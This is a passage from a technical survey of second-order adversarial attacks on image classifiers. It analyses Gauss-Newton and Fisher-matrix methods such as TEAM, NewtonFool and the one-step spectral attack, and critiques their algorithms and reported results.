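The matrix $gg^\top$ contains only products of first derivatives, which the attacker already has. The other term contains the expensive Hessian of $f$, and the Gauss-Newton method drops it. This is the same as replacing $f$ inside the square with its linear approximation. If $d$ is the next change to the image, the cost becomes $\tfrac12(f + g^\top d)^2$, which is smallest when

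$$gg^\top d = -f g .$$

In data fitting, $f$ is the model's error on a data point. Once the model fits well, the errors are small, and so is the dropped term. An attack on a confidence starts at the opposite extreme, with $f$ often close to 1. Take a two-class network whose logit difference is linear in the input, with gradient $a$, and let $s$ be its confidence in the correct class. Then

$$gg^\top = s^2(1-s)^2\,aa^\top, \qquad f\,\nabla^2 f = -s^2(1-s)(2s-1)\,aa^\top .$$

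The dropped term is negative whenever the network classifies the image correctly, and it is larger in magnitude than $gg^\top$ once $s$ exceeds 2/3. Above that threshold, the true cost curves downward along $a$, while the Gauss-Newton model curves upward. At $s = 0.881$, the dropped term is 6.4 times as large as $gg^\top$. The approximation works much better for a logit on a ReLU network, where $\nabla^2 f$ is zero inside each linear piece, so the dropped term is zero too.

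TEAM's main attack needs $\nabla^2 f$, the Hessian of the score, and even a perfect approximation of this kind would not give it, because $gg^\top$ approximates the Hessian of half the score's square. Qian and colleagues describe $gg^\top$ as a substitute for $\nabla^2 f$, but the two matrices can be very different. Doubling a logit doubles its Hessian but quadruples $gg^\top$. In the two-class example at a confidence of 0.881, the Hessian of the confidence is $-0.080\,aa^\top$ and $gg^\top$ is $0.011\,aa^\top$. Using $gg^\top$ in the quadratic model of the confidence would therefore give the model curvature of the wrong sign.

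Squaring also changes the attack's objective. Minimising $\tfrac12 f^2$ pushes $f$ towards zero, which lowers $f$ if it is a confidence but raises it if it is a negative logit. If the correct class has a negative logit, the attack will at first strengthen that class. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the network's predictions unchanged but can change the length of the Gauss-Newton step or reverse its direction.

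### TEAM's algorithm

The January 2020 version gives an untargeted attack:

1. Start with $\delta = 0$. Continue as long as the network gives the original label and $\|\delta\|_p \le C$.
2. Compute the score $f$ of the correct class and its gradient $g$ at the current image. Form $H = gg^\top$ and $\Delta = -\lambda_{\min}(gg^\top)\,I$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue.
3. Replace $\delta$ with $\delta - \alpha\,(H+\Delta)^{-1} g f$, where $\alpha$ is a step size.
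4. Add $\delta$ to the image and return to the test in line 1.

The inverse in line 3 does not exist. The matrix $gg^\top$ maps every vector perpendicular to $g$ to zero, so on MNIST at least 783 of its 784 eigenvalues are zero. Qian and colleagues include $\Delta$ to make the matrix positive definite, but $\Delta$ is zero because $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero for every image, so the matrix stays singular.

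The formula for $\Delta$ would fail even for a matrix with negative eigenvalues, because subtracting $\lambda_{\min}$ raises the smallest eigenvalue only to zero, and a positive definite matrix needs it above zero. The usual repair for Newton's method, given in *ECE6437 Lecture04* (Pattipati, 2018), is to add a positive diagonal matrix that makes the sum positive definite. Here any matrix $\mu I$ with $\mu > 0$ would work. The code behind TEAM's published images presumably did something like this, or used a pseudo-inverse.

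Line 4 contains a different mistake. By then $\delta$ is the sum of all the steps so far, so adding it to an image that already includes the earlier steps counts them again. After three steps $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, the image has moved by $3d_1 + 2d_2 + d_3$. Ten equal steps would move it by 55 times the length of one step, while the budget test in line 1 would count only 10. Adding only the newest step corrects this.

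The choice of norm affects only the budget test; line 3 computes the same step for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. This attack stops when the norm of $\delta$ exceeds a fixed $C$, whereas TEAM's main attack enlarges $C$ until it succeeds.

In July 2020 Qian and colleagues turned the algorithm into a targeted attack. It computes the score and gradient of the target class $t$, and runs until the network outputs $t$ or the budget is used up. But the update still has its minus sign, so if the score is a confidence, each step makes the target class less likely. If the score is a logit, the update moves it towards zero, which raises a negative logit but lowers a positive one. A targeted attack could instead minimise $\tfrac12(1-s_t)^2$, which would push the target's confidence towards 1.

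### Why the step follows the gradient

Suppose the attacker repairs the matrix by adding $\mu I$. The equation for the step becomes

$$(\mu I + gg^\top)\,d = -f g .$$

The Sherman-Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after the addition of a rank-one term. In this case it is

$$(\mu I + gg^\top)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\mu}\left(I - \frac{gg^\top}{\mu + \|g\|_2^2}\right).$$

Multiplying by $-fg$ and using $gg^\top g = \|g\|_2^2\,g$ gives

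$$d = -\frac{f}{\mu}\left(1 - \frac{\|g\|_2^2}{\mu + \|g\|_2^2}\right) g = -\frac{f}{\mu + \|g\|_2^2}\,g .$$

The step is just the gradient multiplied by a number, because the gradient of the cost and the only direction in which the Gauss-Newton matrix has curvature are both parallel to $g$. *Incremental Gauss-Newton Descent for Machine Learning* (Korbit and Zanon, 2024) derives essentially the same formula for training a single-output network on one example at a time. The paper differentiates with respect to the weights instead of the pixels, but the algebra is identical.

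For a numerical example, take a score of $f = 2$ and a gradient of $g = (3,\,4)$, so that $\|g\|_2^2 = 25$. Then $gg^\top$ has the rows $(9,\,12)$ and $(12,\,16)$, and its determinant is $9\cdot16 - 12\cdot12 = 0$. Different amounts of damping give the following steps:

| Damping $\mu$ | Step | Length | Score predicted by the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | (−0.240, −0.320) | 0.400 | 0 |
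| 1 | (−0.231, −0.308) | 0.385 | 0.08 |
| 25 | (−0.120, −0.160) | 0.200 | 1.00 |
| 100 | (−0.048, −0.064) | 0.080 | 1.60 |

Every step changes the two pixels in the ratio 3:4. The step size $\alpha$ also changes only the step's length, so within one iteration $\alpha$ and $\mu$ have the same kind of effect.

The formula does not contain the Hessian of the score, so two networks with the same score and gradient at an image get the same step there, even if their curvature differs. The $\|g\|_2^2$ in the denominator comes from the curvature introduced by squaring the score. The attack can still follow a curved surface over several iterations because it recomputes $g$ each time, as PGD does.

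As $\mu$ goes to zero, the step becomes the one that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use in DeepFool. Without damping, any $d$ that satisfies $g^\top d = -f$ solves the Gauss-Newton equation, and the DeepFool step is the shortest of these solutions. Finding the shortest solution takes a lot of computation in larger least-squares problems, and according to NEOS Guide's *Gauss-Newton Method*, software tends to use alternatives that need less. With one score, finding it requires only the gradient and its squared length. TEAM's printed algorithm instead inverts an $n \times n$ matrix, which on CIFAR-10 takes tens of billions of operations per step. The January paper gives the DeepFool formula in its background section, as an example of a first-order attack that easily gets stuck in local optima.

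The two attacks differ in the score they use. DeepFool's score is zero at the decision boundary, so driving it to zero leads to the boundary. A confidence is never zero, and the prediction changes long before the confidence gets close to zero. In the two-class example, when the logits differ by 2, the distance to the boundary is $2/\|a\|_2$, but the undamped step on the confidence is about $8.4/\|a\|_2$, roughly four times too long. When the logits differ by 10, the step is about 2,200 times too long, because the gradient of the confidence has almost vanished. Enough damping prevents this overshoot, but a $\mu$ much larger than $\|g\|_2^2$ makes the step tiny.

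Korbit and Zanon analyse the practical benefit of dividing by the squared gradient norm in terms of how much a step should change the output. An ordinary gradient step on $\tfrac12 f^2$ changes the linear model of the score by $-\alpha f\|g\|_2^2$, while the undamped Gauss-Newton step changes it by $-\alpha f$, whatever the size of the gradient. For example, rescaling pixel values from between 0 and 1 to between 0 and 255 makes the gradient 255 times smaller. The ordinary step would then have about 65,000 times less effect on the score unless $\alpha$ were retuned, but the Gauss-Newton step would have the same effect as before.

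Korbit and Zanon tested this kind of robustness on FrozenLake, a small reinforcement learning game, by multiplying each input feature by a random integer between −10,000 and 10,000. With a step size of 1, ordinary Q-learning no longer learned anything during the test, while the normalised version remained stable. Lowering the ordinary method's step size to $10^{-8}$ partly compensated for the scaling. They also point out that for a squared loss with a minimum of zero, the same step (up to a constant) follows from the Polyak rule, which sets the step's length from the current loss and the size of its gradient, without using curvature.

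### Turning blank images into digits

Qian and colleagues say the variant is fast but its perturbations are easier to see than they had hoped. In the January version, they blamed the identity matrix added to make $gg^\top$ positive definite. That explanation is doubtful, since damping only shortens each step, and shorter steps with fresh gradients usually overshoot less. In the July version, they said instead that the replacement matrix doesn't work as well as the Hessian, which fits the algebra better. Aiming for a score of zero and adding earlier steps repeatedly could also have made the perturbations larger. Neither version reports a running time or an average perturbation size for the variant, so readers can't check how much faster it is or how much more visible its perturbations are.

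They used the variant for a task where the perturbation can be visible. Starting from an all-black and an all-white image, they looked for perturbations that would make an MNIST network classify each image as each of the ten digits. The network already classified one blank image as a 1 and the other as an 8, which left 18 cases to solve. The resulting images look meaningless to people, but the network classifies them as the chosen digits.

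Researchers had run the same test with two earlier attacks, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a small number of influential pixels, and the Carlini-Wagner attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016). Qian and colleagues note that people can recognise the digits 0, 2, 3 and 5 in the JSMA images but none in their own, and they take this as a sign that their attack is more powerful. But the difference may reflect how each attack distributes its changes. JSMA's changes to individual pixels are large and can easily resemble pen strokes, while a gradient step spreads smaller changes over the whole image. Qian and colleagues claim only a speed advantage over Carlini-Wagner, and they acknowledge that its perturbations were very small.

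The printed algorithms also don't account for the experiment's results. Turning a blank image into a chosen digit requires a targeted attack, but the January algorithm only lowers the score of the current class, and the July algorithm lowers the confidence of the target class instead of raising it. Neither algorithm clips pixel values to the valid range, although any decrease on a black image or increase on a white one falls outside it. The code that produced the images must have differed from both algorithms, at least in the sign of the targeted update.

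### NewtonFool

A very similar attack appeared about two years before TEAM, though neither 2020 version cites it. Jang, Wu and Jha (2017), in *Objective Metrics and Gradient Descent Algorithms for Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, introduced NewtonFool, which applies Newton's root-finding method to the confidence of the predicted class. Let $p$ be the current confidence, $g$ its gradient and $p'$ the confidence wanted after the next step. The linear model gives $p + g^\top d = p'$, and the shortest solution is

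$$d = -\frac{p - p'}{\|g\|_2^2}\,g .$$

With $p' = 0$, this is the undamped Gauss-Newton step on the confidence. NewtonFool avoids that step's extreme length by setting a more modest goal:

$$p - p' = \min\Big\{\eta\,\|x_0\|_2\,\|g\|_2,\;\; p - \tfrac{1}{K}\Big\}.$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image, $K$ is the number of classes and $\eta$ is a constant, which Jang and colleagues set to 0.01. With that value, the first limit keeps each step to at most 1% of the image's $\ell_2$ norm. The second keeps NewtonFool's target confidence at or above $1/K$, or 0.1 on a ten-class network, because below that some other class must have a higher confidence.

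Jang and colleagues write that the method is "nothing but gradient descent" with a particular step size, but claim that it offers a principled way to choose that size. They also argue heuristically that Newton's method could make the attack converge quickly. Their argument uses a small positive target for the confidence, because a point where the confidence reached zero would be a minimum with zero gradient, where the usual convergence theorem does not apply. TEAM's variant has this problem because it aims for zero.

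The NewtonFool experiments used 5,000 MNIST images and 1,200 images of German traffic signs. The networks had no defences and were not especially accurate, at 94.14% on MNIST and 86.12% on the traffic signs. NewtonFool succeeded on every image. It lowered the average confidence in the original class from 0.926 to 0.400 on MNIST, and from 0.896 to 0.245 on the traffic signs.

NewtonFool was up to 49 times faster than DeepFool and up to 800 times faster than JSMA, but somewhat slower than FGSM. Jang and colleagues attribute its speed to using the gradient of only one class, while DeepFool needs the gradients of all classes. This difference matters more on the traffic sign data, which has 43 classes, than on MNIST.

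The comparison of perturbation sizes is less direct, because Jang and colleagues measured only the high-frequency part of each perturbation, which captures fine detail and abrupt changes between pixels, rather than the full $\ell_2$ norm. By this measure, NewtonFool's perturbations were 7% to 11% smaller than DeepFool's on the ten MNIST digits, and 7% to 20% smaller on the six kinds of traffic sign tested. NewtonFool limits each step to 1% of the image's norm, which may explain some of the difference, since DeepFool is designed to reach the boundary in one step and then go slightly past it.

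Jang and colleagues also derived a version that lowers some confidences while raising others, but they did not implement it. It stacks the gradients of the chosen classes into a matrix and uses the pseudo-inverse of that matrix to find the shortest step. This step can combine the gradients, so its direction can differ from that of each one. A Gauss-Newton step can do the same when its matrix covers several outputs. The general form of that matrix is $J^\top H J$, where $J$ holds the gradients of the outputs and $H$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to those outputs. *Krylov Subspace Descent for Deep Learning* (2011) uses this form for training.

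## The Gauss-Newton matrix over all classes

The cross-entropy loss depends on every logit, because the softmax divides by a sum over all classes. Its Gauss-Newton matrix combines the gradients of all the logits, so a step that uses it, unlike the single-score step, need not be parallel to the loss gradient. On a ten-class network, ten gradients are enough to compute the matrix.

### The matrix and its rank

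Let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the $K$ logits with respect to the pixels, and let $s$ be the vector of confidences. Let $e_y$ be the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The first derivative of $L = -\log s_y$ with respect to the logits is $s - e_y$, and the second derivative is $\mathrm{diag}(s) - ss^\top$, where $\mathrm{diag}(s)$ has the confidences on its diagonal. The chain rule then gives the derivatives with respect to the pixels:

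$$g = J^\top(s - e_y), \qquad H = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(s) - ss^\top\big)J + \sum_i (s - e_y)_i\,\nabla^2 z_i .$$

The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix is the first part of $H$:

$$G = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(s) - ss^\top\big)J .$$

The Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out the sum, which contains the Hessians of the logits. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, credits Schraudolph with extending the Gauss-Newton idea in 2002 from squared errors to any loss that is convex in the network's outputs. Replacing each logit with its linear approximation and keeping the softmax and the logarithm exact gives the same matrix. The attack can therefore keep the loss as its objective, whereas TEAM's variant had to square a score and push it towards zero.

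The curvature of $G$ along a direction $d$ has a simple meaning. Let $u_i = \nabla z_i^\top d$ be the slope of logit $i$ in that direction. Then

$$d^\top G\,d = \sum_i s_i u_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i s_i u_i\Big)^2 ,$$

which is the variance of the slopes when class $i$ has probability $s_i$. A variance cannot be negative, so $G$ is positive semidefinite. The variance is zero if all the logits rise at the same rate, since this leaves the confidences unchanged. For the same reason, $\mathrm{diag}(s) - ss^\top$ maps a vector of ones to zero, so its rank is at most $K-1$, and so is the rank of $G$.

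### Nine dimensions instead of thousands

For each wrong class $i$, let $a_i = \nabla z_i - \nabla z_y$ be the gradient of its logit's lead over the correct class. In terms of these vectors,

$$g = \sum_{i\neq y} s_i\,a_i, \qquad G = \sum_{i\neq y} s_i\,a_i a_i^\top - gg^\top .$$

The perturbation that maximizes the quadratic model within an $\ell_2$ budget satisfies $(\lambda I - G)\,d = g$, or $\lambda d = g + Gd$. The right-hand side is a linear combination of the $a_i$, so $d$ is too. On a ten-class network, the attacker can choose nine perpendicular unit vectors that span the $a_i$ and solve for nine coordinates. The perturbation has the same $\ell_2$ length in these coordinates, so the budget is still a limit on that length. On CIFAR-10, the exact solution requires ten gradients and the eigenvectors of a 9×9 matrix, instead of 3,072 Hessian-vector products.

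*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) used a similar shortcut on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. It factored $\mathrm{diag}(s) - ss^\top$ as $MM^\top$ and set $B = J^\top M$, so that $G = BB^\top$. The matrix $B^\top B$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $G$ but is only 1,000×1,000, and multiplying its eigenvectors by $B$ gives the corresponding eigenvectors of $G$. For a ResNet-50, the calculation took about 4.2 seconds on a single graphics card, without storing the 22 billion entries of the Hessian.

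An $\ell_\infty$ budget is harder, because a box in pixel space does not become a box in the nine coordinates. Still, the quadratic model never curves downward, so it has a maximum at a corner of the box, where every pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$. Ignoring ties, the perturbation at that corner satisfies

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g + G\delta) ,$$

and $g + G\delta$ is again a combination of the $a_i$. The best $\ell_\infty$ perturbation therefore has the same form as FGSM's, which takes the sign of the $a_i$ weighted by their confidences, but its weights may differ. The attacker has nine weights to find instead of 3,072 signs.

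### Exact on ReLU networks

The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, with or without max-pooling, so the omitted sum vanishes and $G$ equals the true input Hessian everywhere except on the boundaries between pieces. Inside each piece, an attacker can compute the exact curvature of the loss from $J$ and the confidences alone. These also give the exact Hessian of the confidence, $s_y(gg^\top - G)$.

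Martens states a similar equality for derivatives with respect to the network's weights, but that equality fails once the network has more than one layer. For example, the network $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$ outputs $w_2w_1x$ when $w_1x > 0$, and the mixed second derivative of this output with respect to the two weights is $x$. An attacker holds the weights fixed and varies only the pixels, so these products of weights cause no curvature.

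The sigmoid layer in TEAM's test networks does curve the logits. Qian and colleagues used 200 sigmoid units for MNIST and 256 for CIFAR-10, and each unit adds one direction of curvature, upward or downward depending on the signs of its input and its outgoing weight. A logit's Hessian can therefore have rank up to 200 or 256, compared with at most nine for $G$. On these networks $G$ only approximates the loss Hessian, but it takes little compute and would have been a better substitute than the outer product of a single score's gradient.

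Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, had already proved that the Hessian of a ReLU network's loss with respect to its input is positive semidefinite almost everywhere. They concluded that the search for the worst perturbation is "saddle-free" almost everywhere, but the theorem only describes the loss inside each region where the network is linear. The slope can jump up or down at the boundaries between regions, so saddles can still occur there. For example, four ReLU units can compute a logit difference of $|x_1| - |x_2|$, which has a saddle at the origin even though its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist.

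They also used the theorem to build a second-order attack. Since the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, they could compute a Newton direction with the conjugate gradient method, a standard solver for such matrices. The attack did poorly on an undefended MNIST network with 99.32% accuracy. Its $\ell_2$ version left 33.21% accuracy, while an ordinary $\ell_2$ gradient attack left 14.32%. Its $\ell_\infty$ version left 82.04%, compared with 60.37% for FGSM. Ten-step FGSM also did worse than one-step FGSM, leaving 77.27%, so some of the settings were probably bad.

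A more basic reason to expect a weak attack is that a Newton direction multiplies the gradient by $H^{-1}$, which shrinks its components along the directions of strong curvature. This helps when minimising a convex function, but an attacker is maximising one and wants to move further in those directions. In the two-pixel example with $g = (1,\,0.2)$ and $H = \mathrm{diag}(1,\,10)$, the direction $H^{-1}g$ is $(1,\,0.02)$. A step of length 0.5 along it raises the quadratic model by 0.63, compared with 0.68 for the plain gradient and a maximum of 1.40. The correct formula, $(\lambda I - H)^{-1}g$, amplifies the high-curvature components instead.

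### From two classes to three

With two classes there is only one vector $a$. If $q$ is the confidence in the wrong class, then

$$g = q\,a, \qquad G = q(1-q)\,aa^\top = \frac{1-q}{q}\,gg^\top .$$

The quadratic model has curvature only along the gradient, so its best perturbation is the same as the linear model's: $\epsilon g/\|g\|_2$ under an $\ell_2$ budget and $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ under an $\ell_\infty$ budget. Curvature changes only the predicted increase in loss. When the confidence in the correct class is 0.881, the multiplier $(1-q)/q$ is about 7.4, so the correction can be large without changing the attack. A network with many classes behaves almost the same way if one wrong class is much more probable than the other wrong classes.

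A third class can make a difference. Suppose the correct class has a confidence of 0.6 and the other two have 0.3 and 0.1, with $a_2 = (2,\,0)$ and $a_3 = (0,\,6)$. Then

$$g = (0.6,\,0.6), \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.84 & -0.36 \\ -0.36 & 3.24 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The two wrong classes contribute equally to the gradient, because $0.3\times2 = 0.1\times6$. But curvature grows with the square of the slope, so class 3 contributes three times as much curvature as the other wrong class, despite its lower probability. The top eigenvector of $G$ is $(-0.15,\,0.99)$, which is 53° away from the gradient.

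Assume that the network stays linear over the distances involved, so that the true loss is easy to calculate. It starts at 0.511.

| Direction | Shortest step that changes the label | Loss after a step of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.422 | 0.938 |
| Maximum of the quadratic model | 0.320 | 1.043 |
| Top eigenvector of $G$ | 0.302 | 1.023 |
| Straight towards class 3 (DeepFool) | 0.299 | 1.051 |

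With a budget of 0.35, the single gradient step fails and the second-order attack succeeds, but DeepFool does slightly better with the same logit gradients and no Hessian. This result isn't specific to these numbers, because inside a linear piece the logits after a perturbation are exactly $z + J\delta$. An attacker who has $J$ can therefore calculate the true loss and the true distance to each class boundary within that piece. The quadratic model only approximates that loss, and its one advantage is that its maximum is easy to find.

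As in the two-pixel example, recomputing the gradient also works. After the first step of 0.35, the gradient has become $(0.64,\,1.73)$, and replacing the perturbation with one of the same length in the new direction changes the label. Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?*, derived a general formula for this drift. They considered $m$ plain gradient steps of size $\alpha$ on a ReLU network, without a budget, and assumed that the attack does not switch units on or off. If the Hessian has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $v_i$, the total perturbation is approximately

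$$\delta^{(m)} \approx \sum_i \frac{(1+\alpha\lambda_i)^m - 1}{\lambda_i}\,(g^\top v_i)\,v_i .$$

After a few small steps, every fraction is close to $\alpha m$, so the perturbation is nearly parallel to the gradient. As the attack continues, the components with the largest eigenvalues grow exponentially faster, and the perturbation turns towards the top eigenvector. Cheng and colleagues report that the theoretical perturbations matched real ones well on sixteen ReLU networks. This is encouraging because real attacks do switch units on and off. However, the formula describes PGD only loosely, because PGD takes the sign of each gradient and keeps the perturbation within a budget.

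### When the top curvature direction follows the gradient

Singla and colleagues proved that curvature makes little difference to saliency maps, images that highlight the pixels most important to a prediction, when a ReLU network has high confidence and there are many classes. In that case $G$ has approximately rank one, and its top eigenvector is almost parallel to the gradient.

Their proof gives every wrong class the same tiny confidence $\eta$. Ignoring terms in $\eta^2$, the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(s) - ss^\top$ has one eigenvalue of $K\eta$, one of zero, and $K-2$ equal to $\eta$. The eigenvector for $K\eta$ is proportional to $(1-K,\,1,\,\ldots,\,1)$, and so is $s - e_y$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. Keeping only this largest eigenvalue gives

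$$G \approx \frac{gg^\top}{1-s_y} .$$

This is the two-class formula except for a factor of $s_y$, which is close to 1. In Frobenius norm, the part left out is 3% of the part kept for 1,000 classes, but 28% for ten classes. The result is therefore much less informative about MNIST and CIFAR-10, where researchers have tested most second-order attacks. Singla and colleagues list small numbers of classes as an open problem.

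High confidence alone does not guarantee that the gradient aligns with the top eigenvector of $G$. In the three-class example, if the two wrong classes' confidences shrink towards zero while staying in the ratio 3:1, the gradient still points along $(1,\,1)$, but $G$ approaches a multiple of $\mathrm{diag}(12,\,36)$, whose top eigenvector is 45° away. The proof avoids this by assuming that the wrong classes are equally likely. It also requires that $J$ not stretch the discarded directions much more than the one kept, which is plausible for random weights but not guaranteed for a trained network.

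For each of 1,000 random ImageNet validation images, Singla and colleagues compared a ResNet-50's gradient with the perturbation that maximises the quadratic model minus a penalty $\lambda_2\|\delta\|_2^2$, after scaling both to the same length. The two were close when the network was confident and often very different when it was not. The pattern was similar for an SE-ResNet-50, which the theorem does not cover because the network contains sigmoid units.

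Some of the agreement, however, comes from the penalty. The solution they computed is $(2\lambda_2 I - H)^{-1}g$, the same formula as for an $\ell_2$ budget, and they set $2\lambda_2$ to the largest eigenvalue of $H$ plus 20. At high confidence all the eigenvalues shrink towards zero, so the 20 dominates and the solution is nearly $g/20$ whichever way the eigenvectors point. This corresponds to a very small budget, at which the gradient is almost optimal anyway. The experiment is weaker evidence about larger perturbations, but it does suggest that curvature changes the direction most on low-confidence images, which are often easy to attack because they are already near a boundary.

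### Attacks along the Fisher matrix's top eigenvector

The Fisher information matrix measures how sensitive a probability distribution is to its parameters. To use it for an attack, one treats the pixels as the parameters and the network's confidences as the distribution. Let $g_i = J^\top(s - e_i)$ be the gradient that the loss would have if $i$ were the correct label. The Fisher matrix averages the outer products of these gradients, weighting each label by its confidence:

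$$F = \sum_i s_i\,g_i g_i^\top = J^\top\Big(\sum_i s_i (s-e_i)(s-e_i)^\top\Big)J .$$

Expanding the bracket gives $\mathrm{diag}(s) - ss^\top$, so $F = G$. This holds for every network with a softmax and cross-entropy loss, whether or not it uses ReLU. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) proves the equality for a wider family of losses, whose second derivatives with respect to the outputs are the same for every label. The average must cover all the labels, because using only the true label would give $gg^\top$, which has rank one.

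Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, based an attack on this matrix. They wanted to change the network's confidences as much as possible, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Since the divergence is at its minimum when $\delta = 0$, its Taylor expansion has no linear term:

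$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(s(x)\,\|\,s(x+\delta)\big) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta .$$

For a fixed $\ell_2$ length, the top eigenvector of $F$ maximises this expression. The opposite vector gives the same value, so the attack tries one and switches to the other if the loss does not increase. Zhao and colleagues call this the one-step spectral attack.

The spectral attack is a limiting case of the quadratic model of the loss. As the budget grows, the curvature term outweighs the linear term, and the exact solution turns from the gradient towards the top eigenvector, provided the gradient has some component along it. The spectral attack uses the top eigenvector at every budget, just as a one-step gradient attack always uses the gradient.

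Zhao and colleagues found the eigenvector by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by $F$. Each multiplication needs only the gradients $g_i$. On ImageNet, they sampled about 200 labels instead of using all 1,000. This cut the time per image from 47.79 seconds to 3.15. On CIFAR-10, power iteration took 0.28 seconds, compared with 1.49 for a full eigendecomposition.

They compared the attack with the fast gradient method, a single step along the loss gradient, and searched for the shortest step that would fool the network:

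| Dataset and network | Mean ℓ2 size, gradient | Mean ℓ2 size, spectral | Success rate, gradient | Success rate, spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 2.11 | 1.80 | 94.98% | 95.68% |
| CIFAR-10, reduced VGG | 1.11 | 1.06 | 95.21% | 97.85% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 100% | 100% |

The spectral attack's perturbations were 15% smaller on MNIST, 5% smaller on CIFAR-10 and 2% smaller on ImageNet. The small gain on ImageNet is consistent with the top eigenvector nearly following the gradient when there are many classes. It could also be because the perturbations are shorter there, which makes a linear model more accurate. The gain on MNIST is large enough to matter, but the baseline is weak. The published comparison of smallest perturbations omits DeepFool, which could run on the same ten class gradients that the spectral attack uses.

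Another experiment tested whether MNIST adversarial examples made for one network would fool another. Two of the four networks were ordinary, and the other two were adversarially trained with the fast gradient method. Examples made on the ordinary networks fooled the adversarially trained ones 22.51% of the time on average, while examples made on the adversarially trained networks fooled the ordinary ones 80.52% of the time. Zhao and colleagues had also replaced the ReLU units in the adversarially trained networks with a smooth alternative, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference. Direct attacks on the adversarially trained networks succeeded on every image with a budget of 2.0. This budget is larger than the average perturbation needed on the undefended LeNet-5, so these attacks were not a demanding test of the defence.

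Among 800 random images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, those with a larger top eigenvalue of $F$ tended to need smaller perturbations to fool the network. Zhao and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect adversarial examples from the top 20 eigenvalues. On a ten-class dataset, at most nine of these can be nonzero, so the other eleven could contribute only rounding error.

Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022), in *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, extended the attack to two steps. Their version uses part of the budget to move along the top eigenvector of the Fisher matrix, then recomputes the matrix at the new point and moves along its new top eigenvector. They say this accounts for curvature, by which they mean how the Fisher matrix changes from point to point. A quadratic model built at a single point leaves out that change.

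They first tested it on a small network trained on XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They attacked 5,000 random points, using 60% of the budget on the first step. The two-step attack did better at reasonable budgets, especially near the centre of the input square, where the gradient changes direction fastest. But XOR has only two classes, so the top eigenvector is always parallel to the gradient. The experiment therefore compared one gradient step with two, and the improvement came from recomputing the gradient, as usual.

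On a ten-class MNIST network, the eigenvector and the gradient can differ, and the two-step attack again fooled the network more often than the one-step spectral attack. The gain was small at low budgets, where one step was accurate enough, and largest at intermediate ones. At the highest budgets, according to Tron and colleagues, the approximations behind both attacks break down. They did not compare the two-step attack with any other attack, so the gain on MNIST could also come mostly from recomputing the direction, as PGD does at every step.

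## Attacks built from Hessian-vector products

On a ten-class ReLU network, ten gradients are enough to compute all the curvature inside one linear piece. But smooth activation functions add curvature in the logits, and a dataset with 1,000 classes needs 1,000 gradients. A Hessian-vector product $Hv$ works on any network where second derivatives exist, and takes about as much computation as one or two gradients. It gives the curvature along only one direction $v$, so the attacker has to choose which vectors to multiply.

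### Curvature from two gradients

An attacker can compute $Hv$ exactly by backpropagating twice, because the gradient of the number $g^\top v$, with $v$ held fixed, is $Hv$. Yao and colleagues did this in their study of large-batch training. Most of the attacks below instead approximate $Hv$ with the finite difference $\big(\nabla L(x+\xi v) - \nabla L(x)\big)/\xi$. The attacker already has $\nabla L(x)$, so each product requires one new gradient.

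A smaller step size $\xi$ reduces the error of the finite-difference approximation but amplifies rounding error. Let $v$ have length 1, and suppose the Hessian changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance. In exact arithmetic, the approximation to $Hv$ is then off by at most $M\xi/2$. Rounding errors of up to $u$ in each gradient add up to $2u/\xi$ after division by $\xi$. The sum of the two bounds is smallest at $\xi = 2\sqrt{u/M}$. With $u = 10^{-7}$ and $M = 1$, the best step is about 0.0006, and the error is at most about 0.0006. The bound rises to 0.05 at $\xi = 0.1$ and to 0.02 at $\xi = 10^{-5}$.

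A ReLU network complicates this, because its gradient jumps at the kinks between linear pieces. Suppose that along $v$ the loss has a slope of 1 up to a distance of 0.01 and a slope of 3 beyond it. The second derivative is zero on both sides. A step of 0.001 stops before the kink and correctly gives zero. A step of 0.02 crosses it and gives $(3-1)/0.02 = 100$, while a step of 0.1 gives 20. The last two numbers are average rates of change of the slope over the distance $\xi$, not estimates of $H$. This average may be more useful to an attacker whose perturbation will cross the kink, but then $\xi$ should be about as long as the perturbation, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

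Real perturbations cross many kinks. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) found that an FGSM step of 8/255 on a small CIFAR-10 network switched 7.73% of the ReLU units on or off and changed which value was largest in 20.60% of the max-pooling windows. They tried smoothing the kinks during backpropagation only, replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve close to it, and max pooling with a smooth norm. On a Wide ResNet trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, this reduced accuracy under FGSM from 49.74% to 39.69%. Smoothing may not explain the whole drop, because FGSM also got a second attempt at each image it had failed on. Accuracy under PGD, whose shorter steps switch fewer units at a time, fell only from 4.06% to 3.79%.

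### Power iteration from a flat starting point

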